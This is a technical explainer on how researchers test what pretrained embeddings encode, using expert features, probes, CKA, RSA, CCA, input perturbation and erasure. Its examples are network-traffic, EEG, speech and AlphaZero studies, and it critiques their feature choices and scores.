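# Testing What Pretrained Representations Encode with Expert Features and Input Perturbations

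## Pretrained representations and the questions asked of them

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large body of unlabelled data before it is applied to a particular task. It turns each input, such as a sentence, a brain recording or a stretch of internet traffic, into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called a representation or an embedding. Other software then works from this vector instead of the raw data. The numbers in the vector have no names or units, so an engineer who wants to know whether a traffic model's embeddings reflect how long a connection lasted has to test for it indirectly.

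Researchers test what embeddings encode in two main ways. They can measure how well the embeddings match expert features, which are quantities that specialists define and compute from the data by a known rule. Examples are the duration of a connection and the power of a brain signal in some frequency band. The literature often calls this match "alignment", which here is unrelated to a model's values or goals. Researchers can also change one property of an input and record how the embedding responds, which is called input perturbation. Both tests supplement the usual measure, accuracy on a labelled task, because a model can sometimes score well by relying on quirks of a single dataset.

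### From packets to a vector

When a phone loads a web page, the phone and the server exchange packets, which are small bundles of bytes. Each packet begins with a header, which holds delivery information such as addresses, sequence numbers, and flags that mark the opening or closing of a connection. The payload follows the header and carries the content, which encryption often makes unreadable to anyone in between. A flow is all the packets of one finished session between two endpoints.

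*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula et al., 2025) examines four models that turn flows into vectors. One of them, ET-BERT, takes the payload of a flow's first five packets and ignores the headers. It splits the bytes into tokens (short units from a fixed vocabulary), gives each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer before and computes new ones, in which each token's numbers also depend on the tokens around it. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the part of the network that turns the input into activations is the encoder. ET-BERT's encoder ultimately turns the whole flow into a vector of 768 numbers. The angle between two such vectors measures how similar the two flows are in the model's representation.

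The network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers, come from self-supervised pretraining. For ET-BERT, this meant training the network to fill in hidden tokens and predict the order of packets. The correct answers come from the data, so nobody has to label anything. This suits networking, where encryption, privacy and the volume of traffic keep labelled datasets scarce. The training tasks do not include predicting flow duration or congestion, so if the embeddings reflect such properties, they do so as a by-product.

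Suppose an operator now wants to know which of 215 Android applications produced a flow. This is a downstream task, meaning a labelled task for which the pretrained model is only a starting point. The operator can freeze the encoder's weights and train a small classifier (a "head") on the 768 numbers, or fine-tune the model by continuing to train the encoder's weights on the labelled flows. If the encoder has stayed frozen since pretraining, the application labels have not influenced its embeddings. After fine-tuning, the embeddings reflect both pretraining and the labels, so testing them cannot determine whether a feature was present before fine-tuning.

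### Four questions about one feature

Someone who claims that a traffic model "captures" flow duration could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim may be that a flow's duration can be predicted from its embedding. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model, to estimate duration from the frozen activations, then score it on unseen flows. They compare the score with controls, such as the same probe trained on shuffled durations. A feature that passes counts as encoded. As *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) explains, this result is more about how a layer represents information than about what information it contains. Layers never add information about an input. If X determines Y and Y determines Z, then Z contains no more information about X than Y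 does, or I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information. A time-stamped packet capture already contains the exact duration, and a linear probe measures whether a given layer holds it in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

A different claim is that the overall geometry of the embeddings follows duration, so that flows of similar duration tend to lie close together. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) tests this by scoring, from 0 to 1, how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. CKA and a linear probe can give very different results. If an embedding had 768 independent coordinates with equal variance, and one of them was duration, a linear probe would predict duration perfectly, but linear CKA between the embedding and duration would be 1/√768, or about 0.04. A low CKA therefore shows only that a feature accounts for little of the overall arrangement, not that the feature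 is missing.

Probes and CKA both rely on correlations across the inputs in a dataset, and in real traffic many properties are correlated with each other. Testing whether an embedding changes when a feature of the input is changed requires input perturbation. For example, ET-BERT's input excludes headers, so editing a header cannot change its embeddings. Yet among the expert features that Beltiukov and colleagues computed, the count of SYN flags, header markers that open a connection, matches ET-BERT's embeddings best, though only weakly. Presumably something in the payload varies with that count. However, perturbation may produce an off-distribution input, a flow of a kind that real networks would not carry, and the embedding may change for that reason alone.

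The last question is whether the model's output depends on the feature, since a classifier can ignore information that a probe reads easily. Researchers test this by erasure. They remove the directions that carry a feature such as duration from the activations, run the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how far performance drops. If it drops by more than it does after a matched control, such as removing random directions, they count the feature as used. The result applies only to the task tested, because an encoder without a head makes no decision, and a feature that matters for detecting attacks may not matter when the same encoder classifies applications. Editing the input and observing the output is a similar test, but it does not replace erasure because an edit to a packet can alter many things inside the network at once, and a changed output does not show which of them was responsible.

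### Where the tests come from

Neuroscientists had to compare unlike representations before the builders of traffic models did. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to check computational models of the brain against recordings, but it was hard to say which unit in a model corresponds to which recorded cell, or to which voxel (small block of tissue) in a brain scan. Their method makes this matching unnecessary. For example, a researcher can show the same 50 pictures to a person and a model, then compute for each how dissimilar the responses to every pair of pictures are. This gives two 50-by-50 tables that the researcher can correlate directly, regardless of how many cells or units produced them. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe such a table as a summary of which distinctions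 between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it plays down. According to *Representational maps in the brain*, one influential early application compared visual cortex in humans and monkeys, using brain scans for one and single-cell recordings for the other.

The underlying idea goes back at least to psychological work from 1970, cited in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), that compared people's judgements of similarity with the features that objects share. The method is also used outside brain research. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (2019) extends it to grammatical trees, so that a network's vectors can be compared with structures that linguists define. Comparing embeddings with flow durations is a small extension of this. CKA also works from pairwise comparisons between inputs.

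Probing developed separately. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to the activations of every layer of an image network, without altering the network itself. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. But a successful probe does not by itself show that training produced the information it uses. In another of their experiments, on images of handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random, untrained weights reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

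In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) systematized the probing of sentence representations, extending earlier tasks by two other groups. They wrote ten tasks, each testing one simple property (such as the number of words, the depth of the grammatical tree, or the tense of the main verb) with 100,000 training sentences, and applied them to three kinds of encoder. They also controlled for confounds. For example, long sentences tend to have deep trees, so they sampled sentences to remove the correlation between length and depth. Even so, a probe can succeed on one feature by using another that is closely correlated with it. A plain average of word vectors, which doesn't record which verb is the main one, did well at main-verb tense because in 95.2% of the test sentences that tense is also the most common one in the sentence.

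Input perturbation also goes back to image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output and the activity inside the network at each position. The activity of a group of units fell sharply when the square hid the part of the image they responded to. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups this with other "input modification" methods, which change the input and measure the effect at the output or at intermediate layers. It notes that another team replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixels. The choice of filler matters because photographs rarely contain grey squares or patches of random pixels.

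Erasure, a more recent technique, comes from research on language models. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies it to models of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

### A study of traffic models and a study of EEG models

The EEG study and the traffic study by Beltiukov and colleagues cover the four questions between them, but neither covers all four. The traffic study scores geometry with CKA and edits packets. It uses a probe only to test whether embeddings separate different network conditions, and it does not erase features. The EEG study probes for features and erases them, but it does not edit the recordings or score the geometry. So neither study can show, for example, whether a model uses a feature that has a low CKA in that model.

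Beltiukov and colleagues used the published weights of four models, kept the encoders frozen, and prepared each model's data with its developers' scripts.

| Model | What it takes from a flow | Pretraining | Embedding size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | Payload of the first five packets | Fill in hidden tokens; predict packet order | 768 |
| netFound | Headers, payload and flow data such as the time between packets, from up to 60 packets | Fill in hidden tokens; predict packet order and metadata | 1,024 |
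| YaTC | Headers and payload of the first five packets, laid out like an image | Reconstruct hidden parts of the image | 192 |
| NetMamba | The same as YaTC | The same as YaTC, with a different network architecture | 256 |

The models differ in several ways at once, and Beltiukov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot evaluate a model's data preparation separately from its architecture. When netFound and ET-BERT give different results, the cause could be the headers, the longer input or the extra pretraining tasks. YaTC and NetMamba come closest to a controlled comparison because they share an input format.

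Three of the five datasets come from controlled settings. Crossmarket has about 66,000 flows from the 215 Android applications mentioned above. CIC-IDS2017 has 2.8 million flows of ordinary traffic and common attacks, and CIC-APT-IIoT24 has 3.7 million, covering 25 techniques of long-running, targeted intrusion. The other two come from working networks in 2023. CAIDA has 1.5 million flows from a backbone link between Los Angeles and San Jose, and MAWI has a million from an internet exchange in Tokyo. The study's reference list describes the CAIDA source as a collection of packet header traces, so it is unclear what payload ET-BERT could use there. For the tests on network conditions, the team also generated five datasets of about 100 flows each with an emulator, software that imitates a network under chosen settings.

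The EEG study covers three models, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, and five clinical tasks: detecting depression, detecting stress during mental arithmetic, scoring sleep stages, classifying seizure types and detecting seizures. At each of a model's twelve layers, it averages the activations over electrodes and time, which leaves 200 numbers per recording segment. It tests 63 expert features and gives a separate verdict for each of the 3 × 5 × 63 = 945 combinations of model, task and feature. No person's recordings appear in both the training and the test data. The tasks differ greatly in size. Sleep staging has 8,700 test segments, while the seizure-type task has 105, with only 109 for training, so its verdicts rest on far less evidence.

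The study also gives two different accounts of what it tested. According to the main text, it used released checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that had already been fine-tuned for each task, with the encoder frozen afterwards. According to an appendix, it used public checkpoints whose encoders stayed frozen throughout, with only a linear head trained for each task. If the main text is right, the task labels shaped the activations, so a feature might be readable in the sleep model because of training on sleep labels. If the appendix is right, the labels shaped only the head, but the results still would not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the probe controls shuffle or replace the features and leave the network's weights unchanged. The experiment on handwritten digits showed that random weights can make a good deal readable without any training.

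## Choosing and computing the expert features

The test covers only the expert features that researchers choose. If they leave out network congestion, no score will show whether a traffic model's embeddings reflect it. Researchers also score the embeddings against the computed values of these features, so a mistake in those values can look just like a weakness in the model.

### What the lists contain

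For network traffic, Beltiukov and colleagues used CICFlowMeter, a program that turns each flow into a row of statistics. These include the flow's duration, packet lengths, the time between packets, counts of header flags, and the amount of data an endpoint offers to accept when the connection opens. Many are calculated separately for each direction of the flow.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* lists 63 expert features in six families, drawing on decades of clinical and neuroscience research.

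| Family | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time-domain shape | 10 | Variance; how often the signal crosses zero |
| Spectral power and shape | 16 | Energy in five frequency bands, from delta (0.5–4 Hz) to gamma (30–45 Hz); ratios between bands |
| Time-frequency dynamics | 11 | How much the strength of each band fluctuates |
| Complexity | 7 | How evenly the possible orderings of three successive samples occur |
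| Cross-frequency coupling | 5 | Whether a fast rhythm strengthens at a particular phase of a slow one |
| Cross-channel relations | 14 | Correlation between electrodes |

Speech researchers can choose from several kinds of expert features. Filterbank features give the energy of short slices of sound in a set of frequency bands, phone labels name the speech sound being made, and eGeMAPS is a standard set of voice measurements covering pitch, loudness and voice quality. The choice can determine how good a model appears. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) found that pretrained speech models did well at transcription but often failed to capture cues to emotion in how the words were spoken. Such a model would probably look better if tested with phone labels than with voice measurements.

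For electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, the usual features are intervals between landmarks in each beat, such as the QT interval, which runs from the start of the ventricles' activation to the end of their recovery. In pathology, they include counts of each cell type in a tissue sample. Phone labels and cell counts often come from another trained model, so they include that model's errors.

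### Features that the model's input does not contain

YaTC, NetMamba and ET-BERT read only the first five packets of a flow, but the flow's duration depends on when the last packet arrives. Two long downloads can begin with nearly identical packets and end minutes apart, and no amount of pretraining could make the embeddings distinguish them.

This puts a ceiling on the attainable score. Let Y be the feature and W the part of the input that the model receives. A common score for predictions is R², the share of the feature's variance that they account for. The highest R² that any function of W can reach is

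R²max = Var(E[Y | W]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | W] is the average value of the feature among inputs with the same W. Suppose the time up to the fifth packet has a variance of 1, the time after it has a variance of 9, and the two are independent. A model that captured the first part exactly could then reach an R² of at most 1/10. A probe that scored 0.08 would look like a failure against a maximum of 1, though it would have recovered most of what was available.

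The kind of input matters as well as its length. A packet's bytes do not include its arrival time, which the capturing device records separately. YaTC and NetMamba read bytes, so they can pick up timing only indirectly, for example from the timestamps that some headers carry. netFound receives the gaps between packets directly, and its pretraining includes predicting the timing, total bytes and packet count of each burst of packets (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, *netFound*, 2023, since revised). These quantities closely resemble CICFlowMeter's statistics. The 2025 comparison of four models attributes netFound's better match with expert features to its design, but some of that advantage may come from giving the model similar numbers as input.

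The revised *netFound* paper also lists an "oracle" with a perfect match of 1.0, but this oracle is the CICFlowMeter features themselves, so its score doesn't indicate what a model could achieve from five packets. A more useful reference would be a strong supervised model trained to predict each feature from the same input as the pretrained model. Its score on unseen flows would estimate how much of the feature is recoverable, although a better model might recover more. Researchers can also recompute the feature using only the part of the flow that the model sees, for example by replacing the flow's duration with the time between its first and fifth packets.

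### Features that repeat one another

Averaging scores over a list of features gives extra weight to any property that several of them measure. If eight of ten features measure packet size and score 0.2 each, and the other two measure timing and score 0.6 each, the average is 0.28. Weighting size and timing equally would give 0.4.

CICFlowMeter's list contains features that measure nearly the same thing. NetMamba's five best-matching features are all measures of packet size, and two of them, average forward segment size and mean forward packet length, have identical scores. For netFound, flow duration ties with the total time between forward packets, which is nearly the same quantity.

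Some of the overlap in the EEG list follows from the definitions. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. In the spectral family, the energies of the five bands at an electrode determine the five relative energies and the three ratios between bands, so 13 of the 16 features depend on only five numbers.

The EEG study checked whether this overlap inflated its results for whole families. Within each family, it grouped features whose correlation exceeded 0.8 in absolute value and kept the one with the largest effect from each group. The families' average effects barely changed, but keeping the largest effects tends to push the average up. Grouping within families also misses overlap between them, such as that between a signal's variance and its total band energy. The study's overall counts of encoded and used features still include the duplicates.

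### Features that barely vary

A test can detect little about a feature that hardly varies across a dataset. If a probe's predictions of duration are typically off by one second, its R² is 0.99 when durations have a variance of 100, but 0.5 when they have a variance of 2. Flows with one packet are an extreme case, because their duration is zero, their minimum and maximum packet lengths are equal, and they have no gaps between packets to measure.

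On average, the four traffic models matched expert features less well on CAIDA and MAWI, the two datasets from working networks, than on the three from controlled settings. In 2025, Beltiukov and colleagues took this as a sign that the models struggle to encode established metrics in production environments. In the revised *netFound*, they instead point out that the two datasets contain a high proportion of short flows, which keeps the features from varying realistically. Rescoring the models on samples with matched flow lengths would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the lower scores are weak evidence that the models fail on real traffic.

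In the EEG study, the Higuchi fractal dimension, a measure of how jagged a signal is, was essentially constant on four of the five datasets. The published formula may explain this. For each lag k from 1 to 8 samples, it averages the absolute difference between samples k apart. It then fits the slope of the log of this average against log(1/k) and replaces negative slopes with 0. In most smoothly varying signals, samples further apart differ more, which makes the slope negative. A steady ramp gives −1 and a random walk about −0.5, so both become 0. Higuchi's original measure also divides by k², which raises these slopes to 1 and 1.5. If the code follows the published formula, a probe's failure on this feature is not evidence about what the EEG models encode.

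### Software that computes something else

The EEG study describes several of its features as faster substitutes for the textbook measures. Its "sample entropy", for example, uses the sizes of successive differences in the signal, whereas the standard version counts pairs of similar segments. A representation that matches the substitute well may therefore not match the standard measure. Filtering can also change what a feature measures from one dataset to another. The sleep recordings contain nothing above 35 Hz, so "gamma" there covers only 30–35 Hz.

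The study reports 328 feature columns, but its description implies 348. It computes 49 features at each electrode and summarizes each with six statistics across electrodes. Another ten features compare pairs of electrodes and have five statistics each, and the remaining four are single numbers, which gives 49 × 6 + 10 × 5 + 4 = 348 columns. The difference would make sense if five of the pairwise features had one column each instead of five. Anyone repeating the work would need the code to check this.

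Flow software has to decide where one flow ends and the next begins. If it closes a flow too early, one connection becomes two rows, each with the wrong duration and packet counts. The netFound team found that models could use a shortcut to recognize the Heartbleed attacks in CIC-IDS2017, which exploit a flaw in encryption software. The team removed the shortcut by splitting the flow between attacks, but this also changes the flow's duration and totals. The 2025 traffic study acknowledges that public datasets can be flawed, citing a 2022 investigation by Liu, Engelen and colleagues into errors in CIC-IDS2017 and a related 2018 dataset. One practical check is to recompute a sample of flows with a second program, such as Zeek or NTLFlowLyzer, and inspect the disagreements.

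### AlphaZero and the limits of expert knowledge

Even a correctly computed list of features contains only what experts have thought to define. Chess is a good test of this limitation because programs now play far better than the people who defined its concepts.

Stockfish, a chess program first released in 2008, originally judged positions with a handwritten function. The function's terms included material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility and threats. A separate search explored future moves. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), such functions were limited by their designers' mastery of chess. In 2020, Stockfish's developers made a small neural network its main evaluation function. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned the game by playing against itself, given only the rules.

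McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether AlphaZero's network had nonetheless learned human concepts. They used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero had played against in its matches, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. They computed each concept from the same input the network receives, so the five-packet problem doesn't arise.

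The team drew positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. It fitted separate linear probes to the input and to each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, at many points over a million training steps. For most concepts, it trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For many concepts, probes on the raw input scored low, as did probes on the network from the start of training until about 32,000 steps. After that, scores rose rapidly with depth and typically levelled off by the tenth block. Linear probes could therefore at least partly read many human concepts from the network, even though it was not trained on human games.

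But Stockfish's evaluation terms did not always become easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero improved. The threats term became easier to predict at first, then harder. After about 100,000 training steps, the material term also became harder to predict from the later layers. These scores would therefore be a misleading measure of playing strength, because they could fall while the network's chess was improving.

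The probes' largest errors also showed that the expert feature was incomplete. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function does not account for such a capture because its search would normally find it. In these positions, the activations probably reflected the true situation better than the feature did.

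Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, also analysed how AlphaZero's play developed. Early in training, AlphaZero tried different openings from those humans first played and used a greater variety of moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation, not whether AlphaZero uses the probed concepts.

The study first appeared as a preprint in 2021. A commentary on the Alignment Forum, *linkpost acquisition of chess knowledge in alphazero*, called it a significant improvement but doubted that the approach would extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write concepts as code. Chess researchers have continued to use the list. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the Stockfish 8 terms to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Leela's input represents the board from the perspective of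 the player to move, whereas Stockfish's scores are from White's perspective, so the 2025 paper reverses the sign of the scores when Black is to move. Otherwise, positions that are equivalent in Leela's input could have had opposite target values.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that humans had not named. It kept a candidate concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and an analysis of human and AlphaZero games suggested it was new. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them. This approach can find structure that no expert list contains, but it requires a way to check that a discovered pattern is useful, which chess provides because better moves win games.

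EEG has no comparable check. The EEG study trained a simple classifier on the expert features it had found each model used. In classifying seizure types and detecting stress, roughly 25% to 55% of the models' advantage over random features remained unexplained. The study suggests unnamed signal structure or nonlinear combinations of known features as possible reasons. The classifier may also account for some of the gap. For seizure types, band energies alone scored 0.693 and the full list only 0.630, perhaps because 109 training segments are too few for so many columns. LaBraM scored 0.700 on the same task, so the band energies, which are five well-known features, nearly match it. At least on this task, the gap is poor evidence of undiscovered structure.

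### What to report for each feature

Researchers can establish nearly all of the following before they score any embeddings, so that disappointing scores do not influence which features they keep.

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Definition | The formula, units and software version; any departure from the textbook measure; how values from several packets or electrodes become one number |
| Input window | The part of the flow or recording that the feature depends on, next to the part that each model receives |
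| Variance | The spread in each dataset, and the share of inputs with the most common value |
| Missing values | The number of inputs for which the feature is undefined, and what the software writes in their place |
| Correlation with other features | Groups of near-duplicates, and the average score when each group counts once |
| Best attainable score | The score of a strong supervised model given the same input window, with the same metric and test data |

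## Scoring the match between an embedding and expert features

Researchers start with two tables, X and Y, that have one row per input. Each row of X is an embedding, such as ET-BERT's 768 numbers for a flow, and the matching row of Y holds the expert features of the same flow. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and CKA compare the similarities between inputs in X with those in Y. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of X's columns that correlate with weighted sums of Y's columns. The same embedding can score near 1 on CCA and near 0 on CKA because CKA, unlike CCA, gives more weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

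### Representational similarity analysis

RSA takes the distance between every pair of inputs, once in X and once in Y, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(d_X(i, j), d_Y(i, j)), over all pairs of inputs i < j.

Three flows that last 1, 2 and 10 seconds differ in duration by 1 second (first and second), 9 seconds (first and third) and 8 seconds (second and third). Suppose the distances between their embeddings, in the same order, are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is 0.95, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, is 0.5 because the two largest values are in the opposite order in the two lists. The gap is extreme because there are only three pairs, but it shows why a paper that reports an RSA score should also report the distance measure and type of correlation used.

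With Euclidean distance, the score stays the same if all the embeddings are rotated together, shifted by the same amount or multiplied by a constant, but it changes if a single coordinate is stretched. With cosine distance, a shared shift also changes the score because it alters the angles between embeddings.

A hundred flows give 4,950 pairs, and Crossmarket's 66,000 flows give about 2.2 billion, so in practice researchers work with a sample. The pairs are also not independent, because one odd flow among a hundred affects 99 of the distances. A standard significance test on the 4,950 pairs would therefore greatly overstate the significance of the match. Researchers usually address this by shuffling whole flows in one table many times, recomputing the score each time, and counting how often a shuffled score is at least as good as the original.

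### Canonical correlation analysis, and a result from speech

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the embedding's columns, Xa, and a weighted sum of the feature columns, Yb, that have the highest possible correlation:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all choices of the weights a and b.

CCA then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The output is a list of correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, with at most one for each column of the narrower table, and researchers usually report an average of them. One common variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions in which the data vary little. Another, PWCCA, weights the average toward the correlations that account for more of the representation.

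CCA fits its own weights, so any invertible linear transformation of the embedding leaves the score unchanged. A feature stored in a coordinate with tiny variance therefore counts as much as one that dominates the embedding. When Y has one column, ρ₁² is the R² of a linear regression of the feature on the embedding, so CCA is equivalent to a linear probe scored on the data used to fit it.

Speech researchers have used CCA to compare features with each layer of a model. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) compares the layers of several speech models with filterbank features, phone and word identity, pronunciation, parts of speech and word meaning. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis of versions of HuBERT, a speech model pretrained without transcripts, some using the standard Transformer architecture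 and others the newer Mamba. The team averaged each layer's activations over the duration of each phone, and represented the phone's label as a row of zeros with a single 1. In every version, CCA similarity to the phone labels rose with depth and peaked at or near the final layer. Similarity started lower and rose more steeply in the Mamba versions.

That does not settle which layer represents phones best. Lin and colleagues also grouped each layer's activations into 100 clusters and measured how well the clusters corresponded to single phones. On this measure, most versions peaked in the middle-to-late layers, and some then declined slightly. One likely reason for the disagreement is that clustering uses the distances between activations unchanged, while CCA can magnify an informative direction along which the activations vary little. The training may also explain part of the rise. In the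 second of two rounds of pretraining, the models learned to predict targets derived from the sixth layer of a first-round model, which probably already reflected phones to some extent. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

### Linear CKA

Like RSA, CKA compares the inputs pair by pair, but it uses similarities instead of distances. For linear CKA, the calculation has four steps.

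1. Centre each column of X and Y by subtracting its mean.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ. This is an n-by-n table for n inputs, and its entry K_ij is the dot product of the centred embeddings of inputs i and j.
3. Compute L = YYᵀ in the same way from the expert features.
4. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table:

CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) · tr(L²)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when K and L are proportional, so that the two tables agree about the relative similarity of every pair. It equals 0 when no column of X has any linear correlation with any column of Y.

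CKA, like RSA with Euclidean distance, is invariant to rotation, a shared shift and multiplication by a constant. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, point out that comparing K and L amounts to comparing tables of squared Euclidean distances with centred rows and columns. Linear CKA takes much less computation on large datasets, though, because it can be computed from the columns without listing any pairs. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, which has only 768 entries for a 768-number embedding and one feature.

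The dot product is one measure of similarity, or kernel. A common alternative, the RBF kernel exp(−distance²/2σ²), can pick up nonlinear relationships. Its bandwidth σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

The choice of activations can affect the score as much as the choice of formula. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave a language model 1,024 image captions and compared its activations with an image model's embeddings of the matching pictures. CKA was 0.184 when they averaged the activations over the tokens of the caption prompt. It was 0.410 when they asked the same model to imagine the scene in each caption and averaged over the tokens it generated. A CKA score therefore describes a model together with the method used to extract its vectors.

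### Why a readable feature can score near zero

The effect of variance on CKA is easiest to see with a single expert feature y, such as duration. Any centred embedding can be broken down into uncorrelated patterns u₁, u₂, …, called principal axes. Each uᵢ is a list of n numbers, one for each input, with length 1. Its eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the embedding along that axis. Apart from a constant that cancels out, K = Σ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. The feature's own similarity table is L = yyᵀ. Substituting both into the formula gives

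CKA(X, y) = Σ λᵢ cos²(uᵢ, y) / √(Σ λᵢ²),

where cos(uᵢ, y) is the correlation between the feature and the i-th axis. The R² of a linear regression on the same data is

R² = Σ cos²(uᵢ, y), over the axes with λᵢ > 0.

Both formulas add up the same squared correlations, but CKA weights each one by the variance along its axis. Suppose an embedding has two axes, with variances 9 and 1. CKA is 9/√82, or 0.99, if duration lies exactly along the first axis, and 1/√82, or 0.11, if it lies exactly along the second. A linear regression predicts duration perfectly in both cases.

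When all d axes have equal variance, the formula reduces to CKA = R²/√d, which gives the 1/√768 stated earlier for a perfectly readable feature. The same feature scores 0.072 in a 192-number embedding like YaTC's and 0.031 in a 1,024-number one like netFound's. More generally, no single feature can score above λ₁/√(Σ λᵢ²), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. This limit is 1 only if all of the embedding's variance lies along one axis.

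Lampinen and others found that simple features take up more variance in a network's representations than complex ones. Because CKA gives more weight to high-variance features, its average over a list of expert features may favour the simple ones over those that matter most in the network. A packet-length statistic could score well and a subtle timing pattern poorly, even if the network had learned both.

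A few extreme inputs can also dominate the variance. If the embeddings of 100 flows differ only along one coordinate, which is exactly their duration with a variance of 1, CKA with duration is 1. Moving a single flow of average duration 30 units along a second coordinate lowers CKA to 0.11, although the first coordinate still gives every flow's duration exactly. Davari and others have shown that CKA can be manipulated in trained networks too, so relying on the score alone is risky.

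The expert feature can cause the same problem. Changing duration from seconds to milliseconds does not affect its CKA, but taking its logarithm can. In raw seconds, a few hour-long connections could account for nearly all the variance in a dataset of short ones, and the score would mostly reflect where those few connections lie in the embedding. Reporting the score for both the raw and the log-transformed feature would reveal this. Units do matter when researchers score several features jointly, because a column in microseconds would dominate one in seconds unless both are scaled to the same variance.

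### The scores of the traffic models

Beltiukov and colleagues computed CKA for each feature from CICFlowMeter, a flow-statistics program, and averaged the scores. The table compares their results with the score a perfectly readable feature would get if the embedding's variance were spread evenly over all its dimensions.

| Model | 1/√d | Crossmarket | CIC-APT-IIoT24 | CIC-IDS2017 | CAIDA | MAWI |
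|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| netFound | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.219 | 0.167 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| YaTC | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.070 |
| NetMamba | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.141 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| ET-BERT | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

The paper's scores for individual datasets are safer to quote than its overall averages, some of which do not match the scores in their rows. For example, netFound's five scores average 0.133, but the paper gives 0.143.

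Averaging over features also hides a wide spread. YaTC's best match, the minimum segment size in the forward direction, has a mean CKA of 0.423, about five times the model's overall average. netFound's best match is the amount of data the initiating side offers to accept when the connection opens. Its mean CKA is 0.385, with a standard deviation of 0.352, so the match must be close on some datasets and weak on others.

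ET-BERT's low CKA scores do not establish Beltiukov and colleagues' conclusion that traditional network metrics "cannot be reliably extracted from payload representations alone". On CAIDA, ET-BERT's average of 0.033 is close to the 0.036 that a perfectly readable feature would score in an evenly spread 768-dimensional embedding. The conclusion may well be true anyway, because ET-BERT never receives the headers from which many of the metrics come.

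Real embeddings are not evenly spread, so the 1/√d column is only a reference point, and netFound exceeds it on every dataset. The actual ceiling depends on the eigenvalues, which the paper does not report. It does estimate each embedding's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring embeddings differ. On Crossmarket the estimate is about 6 for netFound and 109 for ET-BERT, and on CAIDA about 5 and 109. If each model's variance were spread evenly over that many directions, multiplying CKA by the square root of the number of directions would give the average R². On Crossmarket this would be 0.38 for netFound and 0.13 for ET-BERT, a much smaller gap than the thirteenfold difference in CKA. On CAIDA it would be 0.12 for netFound and 0.34 for ET-BERT, which reverses their order. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because intrinsic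 dimension is not the quantity in the CKA formula. They do show that the models' ranking could depend on the shape of their embeddings as well as on what the embeddings contain.

Beltiukov and colleagues do not name the kernel they used for CKA. They describe CKA as capturing both linear and nonlinear relationships, which fits an RBF kernel better than a linear one. If they used an RBF kernel, the single-feature formula above does not apply directly, and the ceiling depends on the bandwidth. They have released their code, so readers can check which kernel they used.

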